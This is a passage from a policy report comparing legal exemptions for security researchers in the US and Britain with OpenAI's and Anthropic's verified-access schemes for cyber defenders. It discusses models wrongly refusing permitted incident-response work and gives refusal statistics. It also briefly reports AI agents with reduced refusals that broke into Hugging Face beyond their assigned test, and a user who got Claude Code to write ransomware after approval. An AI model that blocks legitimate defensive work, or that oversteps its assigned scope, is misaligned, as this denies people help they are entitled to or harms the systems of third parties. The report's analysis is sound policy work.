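For the written analysis, the responder decides whether the exclusion applies and can send the file immediately, without waiting for the government to verify their identity or employer. The government may still check afterwards whether the exchange met the conditions. These rules depend mainly on the activity, although the recipient's role also matters, and the treatment of software depends heavily on whether the recipient is a government.

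The main advantage of an exemption during a breach is speed. It also covers defenders whom an approval scheme might overlook, such as independent researchers. The dispute supports testing a rule against specific tasks before enforcing it, because Google's engineers could not tell from broad assurances about legitimate research which messages they could send.

To use the exclusion, responders have to interpret the rule under pressure, and they may be too cautious. Even Google, which had a legal team, asked for a simple flowchart. A small firm might wait for legal advice even when it does not need a licence.

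It is also hard to know how often people abuse the exclusion. An exporter can claim to be helping with an incident, and officials may never examine the claim. BIS requires no paperwork to use ACE, so it has no application records showing how often responders benefit or how often spyware sellers use it as cover. The rule does show that governments were willing to trust defenders without prior approval.

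### Where the comparison with AI refusals fails

A responder subject to a licence requirement still has the file and can study it. If the responder reasonably concludes that an exception applies, they can act without an official's approval. When an AI model wrongly refuses a request, the responder cannot get the answer by accepting legal responsibility. An equivalent exception for AI would have to make the model answer, which depends on system design as well as rules.

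Export controls also affect fewer people than AI safeguards do, because they govern transfers abroad and some disclosures to foreign nationals inside the United States. A safeguard can block a responder who does not intend to share anything with another organisation. Hugging Face could analyse the intruder's log on its own machines without exporting it, but it ran into Anthropic's safeguards as soon as it asked Claude for help.

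The two systems also rely on different people to judge the purpose. An exporter assesses the recipient and may face penalties for ignoring signs of misuse. When a user asks a model for help, the provider is in the exporter's position but often knows little about the user. The threat of later punishment is less useful against an attacker who has a false identity and is in a country that will not cooperate.

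Correcting the export rule required agreement among dozens of governments and then a new American regulation. An AI provider can change a classifier in days, as Anthropic's repeated adjustments to its Fable models suggest. The provider can also tighten a classifier without the public notice and comment that let defenders point out problems in BIS's proposal before it became law.

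## Legal exemptions for security researchers in the United States and Britain

Laws against hacking ban broad kinds of conduct that defenders sometimes need to engage in, such as entering a computer without permission. Lawmakers can exempt defenders based on what they do or who they are. The export-control exclusions for incident response mostly took the first approach. The American exemptions for security research also take it, and are open to anyone who acts in good faith. The British government plans a defence that, on the terms reported in May 2026, only about 300 people could use.

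### The American exemption for breaking digital locks

Section 1201 of US copyright law, which Congress added in 1998, generally makes it unlawful to bypass a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Software is a copyrighted work, so the ban affects security research as well as film piracy. A responder who suspects that an intruder has altered a router's software may have to break the manufacturer's encryption to read it, which can count as bypassing such a measure even if the responder does not intend to copy anything.

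The statute contains some permanent exemptions and a procedure for adding temporary ones. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, may exempt particular classes of works. The Librarian first adopted a general exemption for good-faith security research in 2015. In its current form, it has four main conditions:

- The researcher lawfully acquired the device, or the owner or operator of the system gave permission.
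- The sole purpose is to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith.
- The researcher works in an environment designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public.
- The results serve primarily to make that class of device, or its users, safer, and the researcher does not handle them in a way that facilitates copyright infringement.

None of these conditions concerns the researcher's employer, qualifications or nationality. A student who buys a second-hand router qualifies on the same terms as a security company, and neither has to notify anyone first. But "solely" and "primarily" require a judgement about motive, and a researcher may not get a binding ruling on whether they meet those terms unless somebody sues or prosecutes. The exemption covers only bypassing a lock. It does not allow the researcher to supply others with tools for doing so, and it is no defence to a charge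 under another law, such as the main federal hacking statute.

The exemption expires unless the Librarian renews it. To recommend an exemption, the Register must find that the ban is more likely than not to hinder lawful uses over the next three years. The Library of Congress' *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024) records that nobody opposed renewing the security research exemption that year. The petitioners cited work on flaws in voting machines, smartphones and devices used by the financial industry.

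Exemptions still lapse unless somebody petitions to renew them. In the same round, an exemption that let disabled people use alternative video game controllers lapsed because nobody filed a petition. The Copyright Office had called the case for it strong and recommended that Congress make it permanent. Security researchers have organisations that watch the deadlines, so their exemption is less likely to lapse this way, but they have to make the case again every three years.

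The current exemptions took effect on 28 October 2024, so the next round has to finish by late October 2027. The Copyright Office opened the last round in June 2023 and collected renewal petitions that summer. On the same timetable, the 2027 round would have opened in June 2026.

### Why AI research did not get its own exemption

Researchers also asked in 2024 for an exemption to study the "trustworthiness" of AI systems, including whether they produce biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing material. The Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended against it, and the Librarian agreed. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* (2024), she found that the problems the researchers described came from "third-party control of online platforms" and not from section 1201. An exemption from copyright law would not, for example, restore a researcher's account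 after an AI company suspended it, or make a model answer a request it had refused.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises on these exemptions, would have supported one modelled on the security-research exemption. Suzy Wilson, the Copyright Office's general counsel, said the two bodies disagreed because the NTIA tends to look at policy, while the Office has to decide whether an exemption would remedy the harm described in the petition. She said the refusal was not a judgement on the value of the research.

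### The Justice Department's 2022 charging policy

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 is the main federal hacking law in the United States. Among other things, it criminalises accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. The Act has no general exemption for security research.

On 19 May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the Act for good-faith security research. The department based its definition of such research on the one in the copyright exemption and extended it to online services. Under the policy, a person who looks for flaws in order to extort the owner is not acting in good faith, even if they call the work research.

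Unlike the copyright exemption, the policy does not require the researcher to own the device or have permission. This makes the policy much more useful, because a researcher who has permission does not usually need protection from a law against unauthorised access.

A charging policy protects researchers less than a statute would. The Justice Department can rewrite or withdraw it without a vote in Congress, and prosecutors could then charge researchers for work done while it was in force, normally for up to five years after the work. The policy does not bind state prosecutors, who have their own computer-crime laws. It also does not stop private lawsuits, which the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows in some cases where a computer's owner has suffered a loss. Because the policy is internal guidance, a defendant cannot have a charge dismissed by arguing that a prosecutor misapplied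 it.

The policy's advantage was that the department could adopt it alone. Campaigners in Britain had already been asking Parliament to protect researchers for more than two years, and they were still waiting in late 2026.

### The British law and the case for changing it

Section 1 of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to access a computer knowing that the access is unauthorised, even if the purpose is to warn the owner about a flaw. Chris Anley of NCC Group told MPs that the Act can put defenders at legal risk for routine investigative steps, according to *CSR Bill a “golden opportunity” to reform CMA* (2026) by CyberUp, the main campaign for reform.

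Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill* reports that police came to the door of Simon Whittaker, a security consultant in Belfast, after somebody wrongly connected his research with the 2017 WannaCry attack. In a survey CyberUp published in 2020, 80% of security professionals said they worried about prosecution for doing their jobs. The survey is evidence that the law makes people cautious, but it comes from a campaign and does not measure how often prosecutors charge researchers.

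British ministers have changed their position on giving security researchers a legal defence under the Computer Misuse Act. In January 2025 the science minister, Patrick Vallance, rejected a proposed defence because criminals might exploit it as a loophole. In December the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised one for researchers who met certain safeguards. In May 2026 the government announced in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for new laws, that it would reform the Act through a National Security Bill.

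### The defence reported in May 2026

The government did not publish draft wording with the announcement. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reported the planned terms a week later, citing people officials had briefed.

| Reported term | Critics' objection |
|---|---|
| The defence covers only scanning of internet-facing systems | Commercial services such as Shodan and Censys already scan continuously from outside Britain |
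| Researchers must stop as soon as they identify a flaw | They could not confirm that it is real or assess how serious it is, and owners usually want proof before they act |
| Researchers must carry out the tests in person | Senior staff could not direct junior colleagues or automated tools |
| Only British nationals accredited with the UK Cyber Security Council qualify | About 300 people hold the accreditation, or 0.4% of a workforce of nearly 70,000 |

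The Home Office responded that it was still refining the proposal, so the final terms may be wider. The terms reported so far would help incident responders very little. Most of their work takes place on systems whose owners have given permission, which the Act already allows. They face legal risk when the evidence leads to someone else's machine, where they usually need to do more than scan.

Critics called the accreditation rule "pay to play" and expected it to shut out academics, hobbyists, staff at small companies and people who report flaws for rewards. Together, these groups find a significant share of the flaws that outsiders disclose. Jen Ellis, a policy consultant who advises the government, praised officials for talking to researchers but objected to tying protection to jobs or certificates, since many people do this work independently.

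Security teams increasingly let AI agents search for flaws with little supervision. The reported terms require accredited researchers to carry out tests in person, but they do not make clear whether a researcher who starts such an agent has done so. If not, the defence would exclude one of the fastest-growing ways to search for flaws, which is the only activity it covers.

Some of The Record's sources suspected that officials had designed the reform mainly to address the government's own legal exposure. They described meetings in which the government acknowledged that the Act constrained the police and the National Cyber Security Centre. The Centre responded that its activities comply with the law.

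### Would a broader defence give criminals cover?

The British government is reportedly worried that attackers could exploit a broad legal defence. Industry groups reply that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States all have less restrictive rules, and that none has reported difficulty prosecuting cybercriminals as a result. This is somewhat reassuring, but prosecutors who drop doubtful cases may never report the difficulty. The comparison with the United States also needs care, because the federal hacking law there is broad too and much of the leniency comes from a charging policy.

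The worry is weakest for serious attacks. In July 2026 a London court sentenced Owen Flowers and Thalha Jubair to five and a half years each for the 2024 attack on Transport for London, which caused an estimated £29 million in damage and £10 million in lost income. They were charged under section 3ZA, which covers unauthorised acts that cause or risk serious damage (Poireault, 2026, *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders*). The planned defence would apply only to section 1, so it could not have helped them.

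A false claim of research is more plausible when police catch an intruder after they have entered a system but before they have taken or damaged anything, because their actions might look the same as a researcher's. A court could still look at whether they kept notes, copied more than they needed or told the system's owner. A conduct test depends on facts like these, but they take time to establish and would not always be conclusive.

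Opposition MPs proposed a test of this kind in February 2026. TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026) called for a review of a defence for "ethical vulnerability research". The definition covered access "whether authorised or otherwise" if the researcher intended to find weaknesses and make an essential service more resilient. The researcher also had to keep the findings secure and share them only with the people responsible for the system. The definition did not require any particular qualifications or nationality.

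The minister, Kanishka Narayan, agreed with the principle but thought it impractical to limit a defence to essential services. He wanted one "broad enough to apply economy-wide", and MPs withdrew the proposal after his assurances. The terms reported three months later would apply in every sector, but to very few people. Labour had gone further in opposition by proposing a public-interest defence for hackers, according to The Record's *UK moves to shield security researchers in cybercrime law overhaul*.

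### Where the British bill stands

As of May, the government was expected to introduce the National Security Bill later in 2026, and in July the CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform* still described it as forthcoming. The National Security (State Threats) Bill, which passed the House of Commons on 17 June, is a separate bill.

The planned reforms also include new orders restricting what suspected hackers may do. Paul Foster, who leads the National Crime Agency's cybercrime unit, expects these to arrive later, in late 2027 or early 2028. If the research defence follows the same timetable, responders will work under the unchanged 1990 Act for at least another year.

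Keir Starmer's resignation in July adds some uncertainty. His successor, Andy Burnham, reappointed the cybersecurity minister (The Record, *Andy Burnham signals continuity on UK cyber policy*, 2026), but the Home Office leads on the Computer Misuse Act.

### A responder finds the attacker's server

Suppose a responder is investigating a theft of customer records. The malware on the victim's network contains the address of an outside server and the password it used to upload files there. The responder could log in and learn within minutes which customers to warn. If the responder waits, the intruder may move the files. The July agents similarly kept stolen Hugging Face credentials in an outside storage account.

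In the United States, logging in would probably break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The victim owns the stolen files but has no authority over the server, and finding a password does not give the responder permission to use it. The copyright exemption would not help, because the responder did not acquire the server lawfully and does not have its operator's consent. Even if the exemption applied, it would not be a defence to a hacking charge.

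The charging policy comes closer to covering this, but probably does not. It protects people who investigate a security flaw, and this responder wants to read a list of files. The responder could argue that the list helps to explain the flaw in the victim's own network, but the policy's definition is mainly about making computers like the one entered, or their users, safer. A prosecutor might well see no purpose in charging the victim's own investigator, but the responder would be relying on that judgement after ignoring the Justice Department's published advice that victims should not enter other systems that seem to be involved in an attack. A bill introduced in Congress in 2017 and again in 2019 would have given victims a limited defence for leaving their own networks to investigate, but it did not pass.

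In Britain, the responder would know that the access was unauthorised, which is enough for the section 1 offence. The planned defence would not cover the responder, even if they were one of the 300 accredited people, because logging in goes beyond scanning. The Record describes a researcher whose company works with the police and who had entered a criminal's network during an investigation. A senior officer told the researcher not to worry, since prosecutors would consider the public interest. Like the American policy, this assurance relies on prosecutors' discretion, but it comes with no written definition or commitment to follow one. Researchers pointed out that a company cannot get insurance or instruct its staff based on such a remark.

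The responder's good motive is therefore not enough in either country. There are sound reasons for caution. Attackers often use hijacked machines, so the server may belong to a hospital or a small business, and it may hold files from other victims. Logging in could also alert the intruder or change evidence that police need. But any harm from waiting falls on the customers whose records are on the server.

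The responder's best lawful option may be to find out who controls the machine. If it belongs to a hijacked business that agrees to a search, the access is authorised under both countries' hacking laws, so the responder needs no exemption. If the attacker rented it, the responder can ask the hosting company to preserve the contents and ask the police to obtain them. The attacker could delete everything before either approach succeeds.

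In this case, it would be a false block if a model refused to decode the malware and reveal the server's address, because the responder has every right to study what the intruder left on the victim's machines. Refusing to log in to the server for the responder would not be a false block, because logging in is probably illegal in both countries, however understandable the request.

### Credentials and conduct

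A police officer or prosecutor can quickly check whether somebody holds an accreditation, and the holder knows before starting work that they meet that condition. But such a test can exclude many capable people. In Britain, even if the Council accredited ten times as many people, more than 95% of the workforce would still not qualify, nor would any foreign researcher who finds a flaw in a British system.

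Credentials also reveal little about what a person will do. The first person convicted under section 3ZA, the offence in the Transport for London case, was an employee of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and had presumably passed much stricter checks than professional accreditation requires.

A conduct test doesn't exclude the student with a second-hand router, but people can't be sure they have passed it until an authority agrees, perhaps years later. As with the export-control exclusions, people without lawyers may be too cautious to rely on it. So a conduct test can still favour established firms, though less than accreditation does.

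The reported British plan requires a credential and also sets a narrow conduct test, so it has some of the drawbacks of both. The credential requirement would exclude most researchers from the defence. Accredited researchers would still have to judge when a suspicious scan result becomes an identified flaw, because they would lose the protection if they continued past that point.

CyberUp has instead proposed that courts weigh the harm and benefit of a person's actions, their proportionality, and the person's intent and competence. A qualification would then be useful evidence but not a requirement. This seems fairer to independent researchers, but it leaves more for the court to decide, so researchers would be less certain in advance whether they were protected.

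Courts can judge researchers by their conduct because the research has already happened and there is time to examine the evidence. An AI provider has to decide whether to help before its model answers, often within seconds. A credential is much easier to check at that speed, even though requiring one excludes some people whose conduct would qualify.

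## Verified access at OpenAI and Anthropic

The verified-access schemes at OpenAI and Anthropic suit security teams that enrol before an incident. A company that first applies during a breach has to wait for an ordinary review, because as of early December 2026 neither provider had published a faster route for active incidents.

### How the schemes grew

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. When GPT-5.5 was its main model, OpenAI offered three levels of access: the standard model, the same model with looser safeguards for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised version for authorised attacks on one's own systems. According to The Hacker News (2026), OpenAI introduced Daybreak in May. Trusted Access is now part of that wider set of security products. On 10 August OpenAI replaced the three levels with two, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for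 vulnerability research and security testing.

Anthropic launched its Cyber Verification Program in April alongside Claude Opus 4.7 and new cybersecurity classifiers. The security tools newsletter AppSec Santa quotes the launch post, in which Anthropic wrote that experience with these safeguards would help it release its stronger Mythos models widely.

For its first six months the program had a single level and covered only Opus and Sonnet models, which limited its use when Claude Fable 5 came out in June and defenders found the new model far stricter. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute complained that Fable 5 passed his routine incident response work to a weaker model, but joining the program would not have changed that. When Hugging Face needed help in July, Anthropic could have loosened the safeguards on Opus for Hugging Face's team, but the program did not extend to Fable. Only members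 of Project Glasswing, a small group of organisations that secure critical software, had direct access to a Mythos model.

Anthropic closed this gap on 6 October, when it divided the program into three tiers and added Mythos 5.1. The program now also includes Mythos 5.2.

### What each scheme offers now

| | OpenAI Daybreak | Anthropic Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| Tier for incident response | Blue | Defense Access |
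| Higher tiers | Red | Red Team Access, Specialized Access |
| Newest models with looser safeguards in the basic tier | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 |
| Target for a decision | None | Defense: two days; Red Team: two weeks; Specialized: none |
| Who turns it on | An administrator, then often the user | Nobody on smaller plans; an administrator on Enterprise and API plans |
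| Data retention | Arranged separately | Required, with some exemptions |
| Work for clients | Partner firms only | Separate approval, about a week |
| Published fast route for incidents | None | None |

According to OpenAI, the Blue tier covers defensive work such as incident response, malware analysis, vulnerability triage and checking patches. Red adds advanced security assessments and controlled vulnerability research, and is open only to organisations. After approval for either tier, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for particular people or projects. Anyone using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, then has to switch it on before making a request.

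Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some older models. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards under Blue, and a customer needs Red to reduce them. A responder with Blue who picks the newest model therefore faces the same safeguards as an unverified user.

The earlier GPT-6 Astra also keeps its standard safeguards under Daybreak Blue, unless the organisation has Red approval too. In OpenAI's published comparison, Astra completed 92% of requests to build a proof-of-concept exploit under Blue, but a company with only Blue cannot currently get the version tested. OpenAI says it is working to reduce Astra's refusals under Blue.

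Even where Blue applies, it may leave the model's own refusals in place. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, with its ordinary safeguards, completed 1.5% of requests for advanced attack work, such as chaining exploits and bypassing logins. It completed 2.0% under Blue, which removed the separate filters. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and offers only through Red, completed 95%. For these requests, then, nearly all the refusals came from the model's training. The test did not cover ordinary malware analysis, so it does not show how much Blue helps a responder.

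Anthropic's Defense Access explicitly covers incident response and malware analysis, and both organisations and individuals can apply. Red Team Access is for penetration testers and similar teams, with up to 75 approved users. Specialized Access, with up to 25 approved users, is for authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and the networks that move money between banks. Anthropic reviews each Specialized Access application with the US government. Applicants for a higher tier who qualify for a lower one get the lower tier during the review.

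Some activities remain off limits in every tier:

- mass destruction of data or devices
- denial-of-service attacks
- damage in the physical world
- extortion
- election interference
- any request with stated malicious intent

A responder rarely needs help doing any of these things, but may need to show a model evidence of them. A ransom note, for example, expresses the attacker's malicious intent rather than the responder's. Anthropic does not explain how its safeguards distinguish such evidence from a request for help with an attack.

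These terms change often, so responders should reread them before relying on them. In the spring, Anthropic promised on its application form to decide within two business days. An early October version of its terms set a target of seven business days. The target for Defense Access is now two days, while Red Team reviews are taking longer than their two-week target because of high demand.

### Why the providers ask for identities and records

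Both companies acknowledge that their ordinary safeguards hinder defenders. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) states that the safeguards on the company's generally available models "block most cyber work". Anthropic keeps them that strict to limit what malicious users can do, and offers defenders the program as the way around them.

OpenAI says it controls access to models with fewer safeguards because customers may misuse them and because the models themselves may act against their users' wishes. The July breach illustrates the second risk. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had reduced refusals and went far beyond their assigned test. OpenAI responds to these risks with identity checks, monitoring and legal attestations. It also encourages Daybreak customers who use Codex to have risky actions reviewed in a separate step before they run. According to CyberScoop's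 *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services*, OpenAI supervises organisations in Red especially closely.

Anthropic sets its tiers by the kind of security work an applicant does, and the higher tiers require more evidence and stronger security controls. All three tiers let approved users prompt the models directly. For other customers, Anthropic is building its strongest models into security products that return only specific results. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access carries the greatest risk because it lets a malicious user steer the model towards harmful work. The risk is much lower when a customer receives only a finished patch or a security alert. This reasoning is sound for routine products, but an investigation depends on follow-up questions that nobody can specify in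 advance, so responders need the direct access that Anthropic considers riskiest.

Anthropic retains records to look for harmful use and identify bad actors among the people it has approved. A provider that deletes every conversation cannot later check whether an approved company did the work it described. For the same reason, Anthropic restricts the program on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that does not yet let Anthropic's staff review automated warnings.

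Anthropic's program normally requires customers to let the company keep what they submit, which is a problem for organisations that have promised not to leave customer data with outside companies. A responder's files may include live passwords and personal records. Anthropic's original application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations with zero data retention, an arrangement under which Anthropic does not store their conversations. Anthropic later suggested that API customers with this arrangement set up a separate workspace with retention turned on.

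Organisations that already have a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos can now use the program without data retention for their own security work. Others are waiting for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in September that these safeguards combine zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. They will let eligible customers keep the records in cloud storage they control, but were not generally available by early December.

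Approval for OpenAI's Daybreak does not include zero data retention. A customer who needs it has to arrange it separately for the exact account in use, which adds one more setting to check before uploading an intruder's files.

The account-security rules protect against account theft. An account with looser safeguards is worth more to a criminal than an ordinary one, and a stolen login would let the criminal skip the identity check. For Defense Access, a company must attest that it uses multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. It must also replace its API keys, the credentials its software uses to reach Claude, at least every seven days.

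From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will require phishing-resistant MFA, such as passkeys or physical security keys, and will stop accepting API keys. Software will have to use short-lived credentials instead. Anthropic has good reason to tighten these rules, since applicants in the middle of a breach are the most likely to have an intruder reading their passwords, but they also have the least time to comply.

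Passing the checks does not guarantee approval. In October Anthropic listed other things it considers, including whether a government could compel an organisation to hand over its access. It is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. An incident response firm that works mostly for police forces may therefore find it harder to get approved than one that works for retailers.

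### A 40-person company applies on a Saturday

A hypothetical manufacturer has 40 employees, a Claude Team plan, a company ChatGPT workspace and one IT administrator. On a Saturday morning in early December, the administrator finds an unfamiliar program on the file server and a scrambled script that starts it. The company has never applied for verified access, and Claude and ChatGPT both decline to unscramble the script.

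At Anthropic, the application goes like this:

1. **An owner of the Claude account has to apply.** If the owner is a finance director who is away for the weekend, the administrator cannot submit the application and work stalls at once.
2. **The owner proves who they are and what the company is.** This takes the company's legal name, address and registration number, a physical identity document and perhaps a live selfie. Nobody can edit or cancel the application after submitting it, so a rushed mistake can be expensive.
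3. **The company attests to its security.** If some staff still log in with only a password, the administrator has to set up MFA before the owner can truthfully sign. From 15 December that means the phishing-resistant kind.
4. **Anthropic reviews the application.** Two days from Saturday is Monday, but Anthropic does not say whether weekends count. If they do not, the target is Tuesday. After a rejection, the company has to wait seven days before applying again.
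5. **Access starts.** On a Team plan it switches on automatically for all 40 employees. On an Enterprise or API plan, an administrator would first have to assign it to a role or workspace.
6. **The administrator tries the script again.** Some blocks on permitted work may remain.

At OpenAI, the company follows the route described in OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*:

1. **An administrator submits an intake form.** Any employee can start it, but it stalls without an administrator's approval.
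2. **Persona, an identity-checking company, emails the contact named on the form.** The message may land in a spam folder, or in a mail system that the company has shut down because of the breach.
3. **OpenAI decides whether the company is eligible.** It promises no date, and its support staff cannot override the result.
4. **A workspace owner enables Blue for the right people.** The change takes about 10 minutes, or up to 15 for an API project.
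5. **The administrator switches Daybreak on and chooses a model.** Choosing GPT-6.2 Astra would leave the standard safeguards in place, so the administrator needs to know to pick GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna.
6. **The administrator tries the script again.** Here too, a block may remain.

Applying as an individual is not necessarily quicker. OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid plan and a physical security key that meets a particular standard; a passkey saved on a phone does not count. Unless someone already has a suitable key, the administrator has to buy one before the identity check can begin. Individual accounts also need a stricter login setting that OpenAI does not offer on business-managed accounts. Anthropic's individual route is meant for people such as independent researchers and covers only the applicant, so it is a poor fit for an employee investigating an employer's network.

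The longest wait is for the provider's decision. If everything goes well, the company can expect an answer from Anthropic on Monday or Tuesday, but OpenAI gives no date. Approval the following week would be too late to help stop an intruder as fast as the group Microsoft tracked in the autumn, which sometimes needed less than three hours. It could still help with the rest of the investigation and the repairs.

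A public body of the same size would have an assurance of approval that the private manufacturer lacks. OpenAI has said it will approve every verified government entity for Blue, at half the usual price, though a city's water department would still have to pass verification. In September OpenAI also described a pilot with MS-ISAC, an organisation that shares threat information with public bodies and supports them during incidents.

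### The response firm the company hires

On Saturday afternoon the manufacturer hires an outside incident response firm. Whether the firm can use a hosted model with looser safeguards depends on which approvals it obtained beforehand:

| The firm's position on Saturday | When it can use the model for the client |
|---|---|
| Approved by Anthropic for this client service | At once |
| Defense Access for its own systems only | After about a week |
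| No Anthropic approval | After about nine days |
| An OpenAI partner whose service is already running | At once |
| Ordinary Daybreak access, or none | No date |

The Anthropic figures apply only if the company meets its targets. Defense Access by itself covers only a firm's own code, products and infrastructure, and its independent bug hunting. The firm needs a second approval, for a "managed service", before its staff can work on a client's systems. It can apply for this only after joining the program, so a firm with neither approval has to wait for two reviews in a row.

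In the second application, the firm must explain how the service runs, who operates the model and what customers receive. It must also name a company officer who signs off on the application, so a weekend can delay this step too. A firm that goes ahead without approval breaks the program's terms and can lose its access, which would hurt its other clients as well as this one.

Even when a firm is approved, the manufacturer's administrator may not prompt Claude or see its raw output, only finished material that the firm's staff have reviewed. The administrator knows which servers matter and which late-night logins are normal, so the analysts will have to relay a lot of questions in a fast investigation. The review has some value, because an experienced analyst may catch a mistake that the administrator would miss.

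OpenAI's onboarding guide limits Daybreak to a company's own internal work and rules out "externally offered security services". Users may analyse systems they have explicit permission to test, but a client's consent alone does not let a response firm use Daybreak for that client. The firm has to join the partner programme, which OpenAI began in June, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

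The programme does cover incident response. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and NCC Group among the partners, and explains that a partner's access to the models does not extend to its customers. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network*, a firm that wants to join has to apply, hold discussions with OpenAI, and build and test its service before launching it. OpenAI guarantees neither acceptance nor a date, so no firm could complete the process during this breach.

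A member firm's service may not be ready yet. When the consultancy TrustedSec joined in October, it said it planned to use Blue and Red in its consulting work "where approved". The manufacturer should therefore ask whether the firm can use a model on a client's malware that day, and which one, before relying on the service.

The firm's analysts might avoid the problem by working from the manufacturer's account, but the published terms do not make clear whether either provider would treat that as the manufacturer's internal work. OpenAI's ban on externally offered services makes this approach risky, and it would not help on Saturday because the manufacturer has no approval yet. A firm without its own approvals will probably do better to run an open-weight model, as some security researchers already do.

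### What applicants have found

In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models, but it gave no figure. Individual accounts give a better idea of what happens after someone applies for verified access, although people with unusually good or bad experiences are more likely to write about them.

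AppSec Santa's account is the most encouraging. In the spring, its author was studying a worm that stole developers' credentials and looked for AI coding tools on their machines. Claude Code, one of the worm's targets, refused to explain how the malware sent the credentials out. The author applied to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program at noon and was approved at 3:27 p.m. Claude then answered essentially the same question in detail.

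The refused request was for exactly the sort of work responders do, and a wait of three and a half hours would be tolerable in many breaches. But this applicant could point to published research on the same worm, which made the claim easy to check. The program was also only weeks old and had few members. The author describes filling in a short online form and mentions no identity document. The manufacturer would now face a fuller check, and it probably has no public record of security work.

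Even then, others waited longer. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026), who does authorised attack testing, describes being blocked in April after asking Claude Code to look for patterns in new settings for Git, a tool that tracks changes to code. Approval took a few days. Helton then got Claude Code to write ransomware, although Anthropic had said that would stay off limits.

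Helton concluded that the verification was not very robust. One screenshot from April is weak evidence about the safeguards in December, but it supports Anthropic's decision to add stricter checks. A light review gets defenders access sooner, but it also makes it easier for a criminal with a plausible story to get access.

By September applicants had to show an official photo ID. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, van de Meer (2026) describes applying after Opus 5.5 stopped mid-session, although van de Meer had not planned any offensive work. Earlier blocks had come while van de Meer was tracking down an ordinary bug in the FreeBSD operating system. One possible reason is that the classifiers also read material the user did not type, such as files and search results. An incident responder's files are full of the attacker's material, so careful wording may not prevent a block. Van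 de Meer nonetheless supported the restriction and would have worried if Anthropic had not had one.

Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email from early September, lists basic penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounties as examples of the work that approval unblocks, but does not list incident response. The October terms name incident response, which should at least make it easier for responders to tell whether they qualify.

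OpenAI has rejected some applicants without telling them why. In a forum thread, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a user reported passing the identity check and still being turned down. An OpenAI support reply said the company could not override or explain the result and that the scheme did not allow retries or appeals. OpenAI now lets some applicants try again, but support still cannot change a decision.

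Approved users have lost access too. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), one person reported losing Blue on 19 August after using it normally the day before. OpenAI has since acknowledged that it removed some individual accounts' access while correcting a fault in its verification process. It apologised and asked those users to apply again, without guaranteeing approval. Anybody relying on verified access for emergencies should therefore test it regularly.

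A government can also interfere with access. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter in June against the Trump administration's move to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Alex Stamos, who organised the letter, argued that the move set a precedent against using American models for defensive research. For a responder, such a restriction could have the same result as a refusal. In the week before, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) had described how much power the two companies were gaining over which defenders got the best tools, but the administration's move showed that the companies' approval might not be enough.

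Both companies can still block requests from users they have approved, as Chris Thompson of RemoteThreat complained in July. OpenAI warns that its filters and models may still stop some requests in Daybreak, even in Red. Neither company has published how often it wrongly blocks approved incident responders, so a team cannot tell in advance how many false blocks to expect.

OpenAI tells approved users who hit an unexpected block to check their settings, then contact support with details such as the request's ID and the exact message, leaving out secrets and confidential third-party data. This is reasonable for fixing a recurring fault, but during a breach it adds to a responder's work, and OpenAI doesn't promise to reply within a set time.

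### Whether an active breach speeds things up

Neither company's published terms give priority to applicants under attack. Anthropic recommends evidence that speeds up a review, such as links to public registries and documents with names that match the application, but its list does not include an active breach. It tells applicants whose review runs past the target that they do not need to contact support. OpenAI says only that timing depends on its wider review and on setting up the account. It asks about "timing constraints" in its onboarding guide, but in requests to correct a faulty setup, which a company can make only once it is in the process.

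Staff may still make exceptions. If the account of the OpenCode breach is accurate, OpenAI widened a team's access during the incident. But Hugging Face did not join OpenAI's scheme until eight days after the agents' last action. Both cases involved well-known AI developers that could probably reach someone at OpenAI directly. The manufacturer has only a support form, and the people who answer it cannot approve its application.

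## Designs for defender access, tested on one breach

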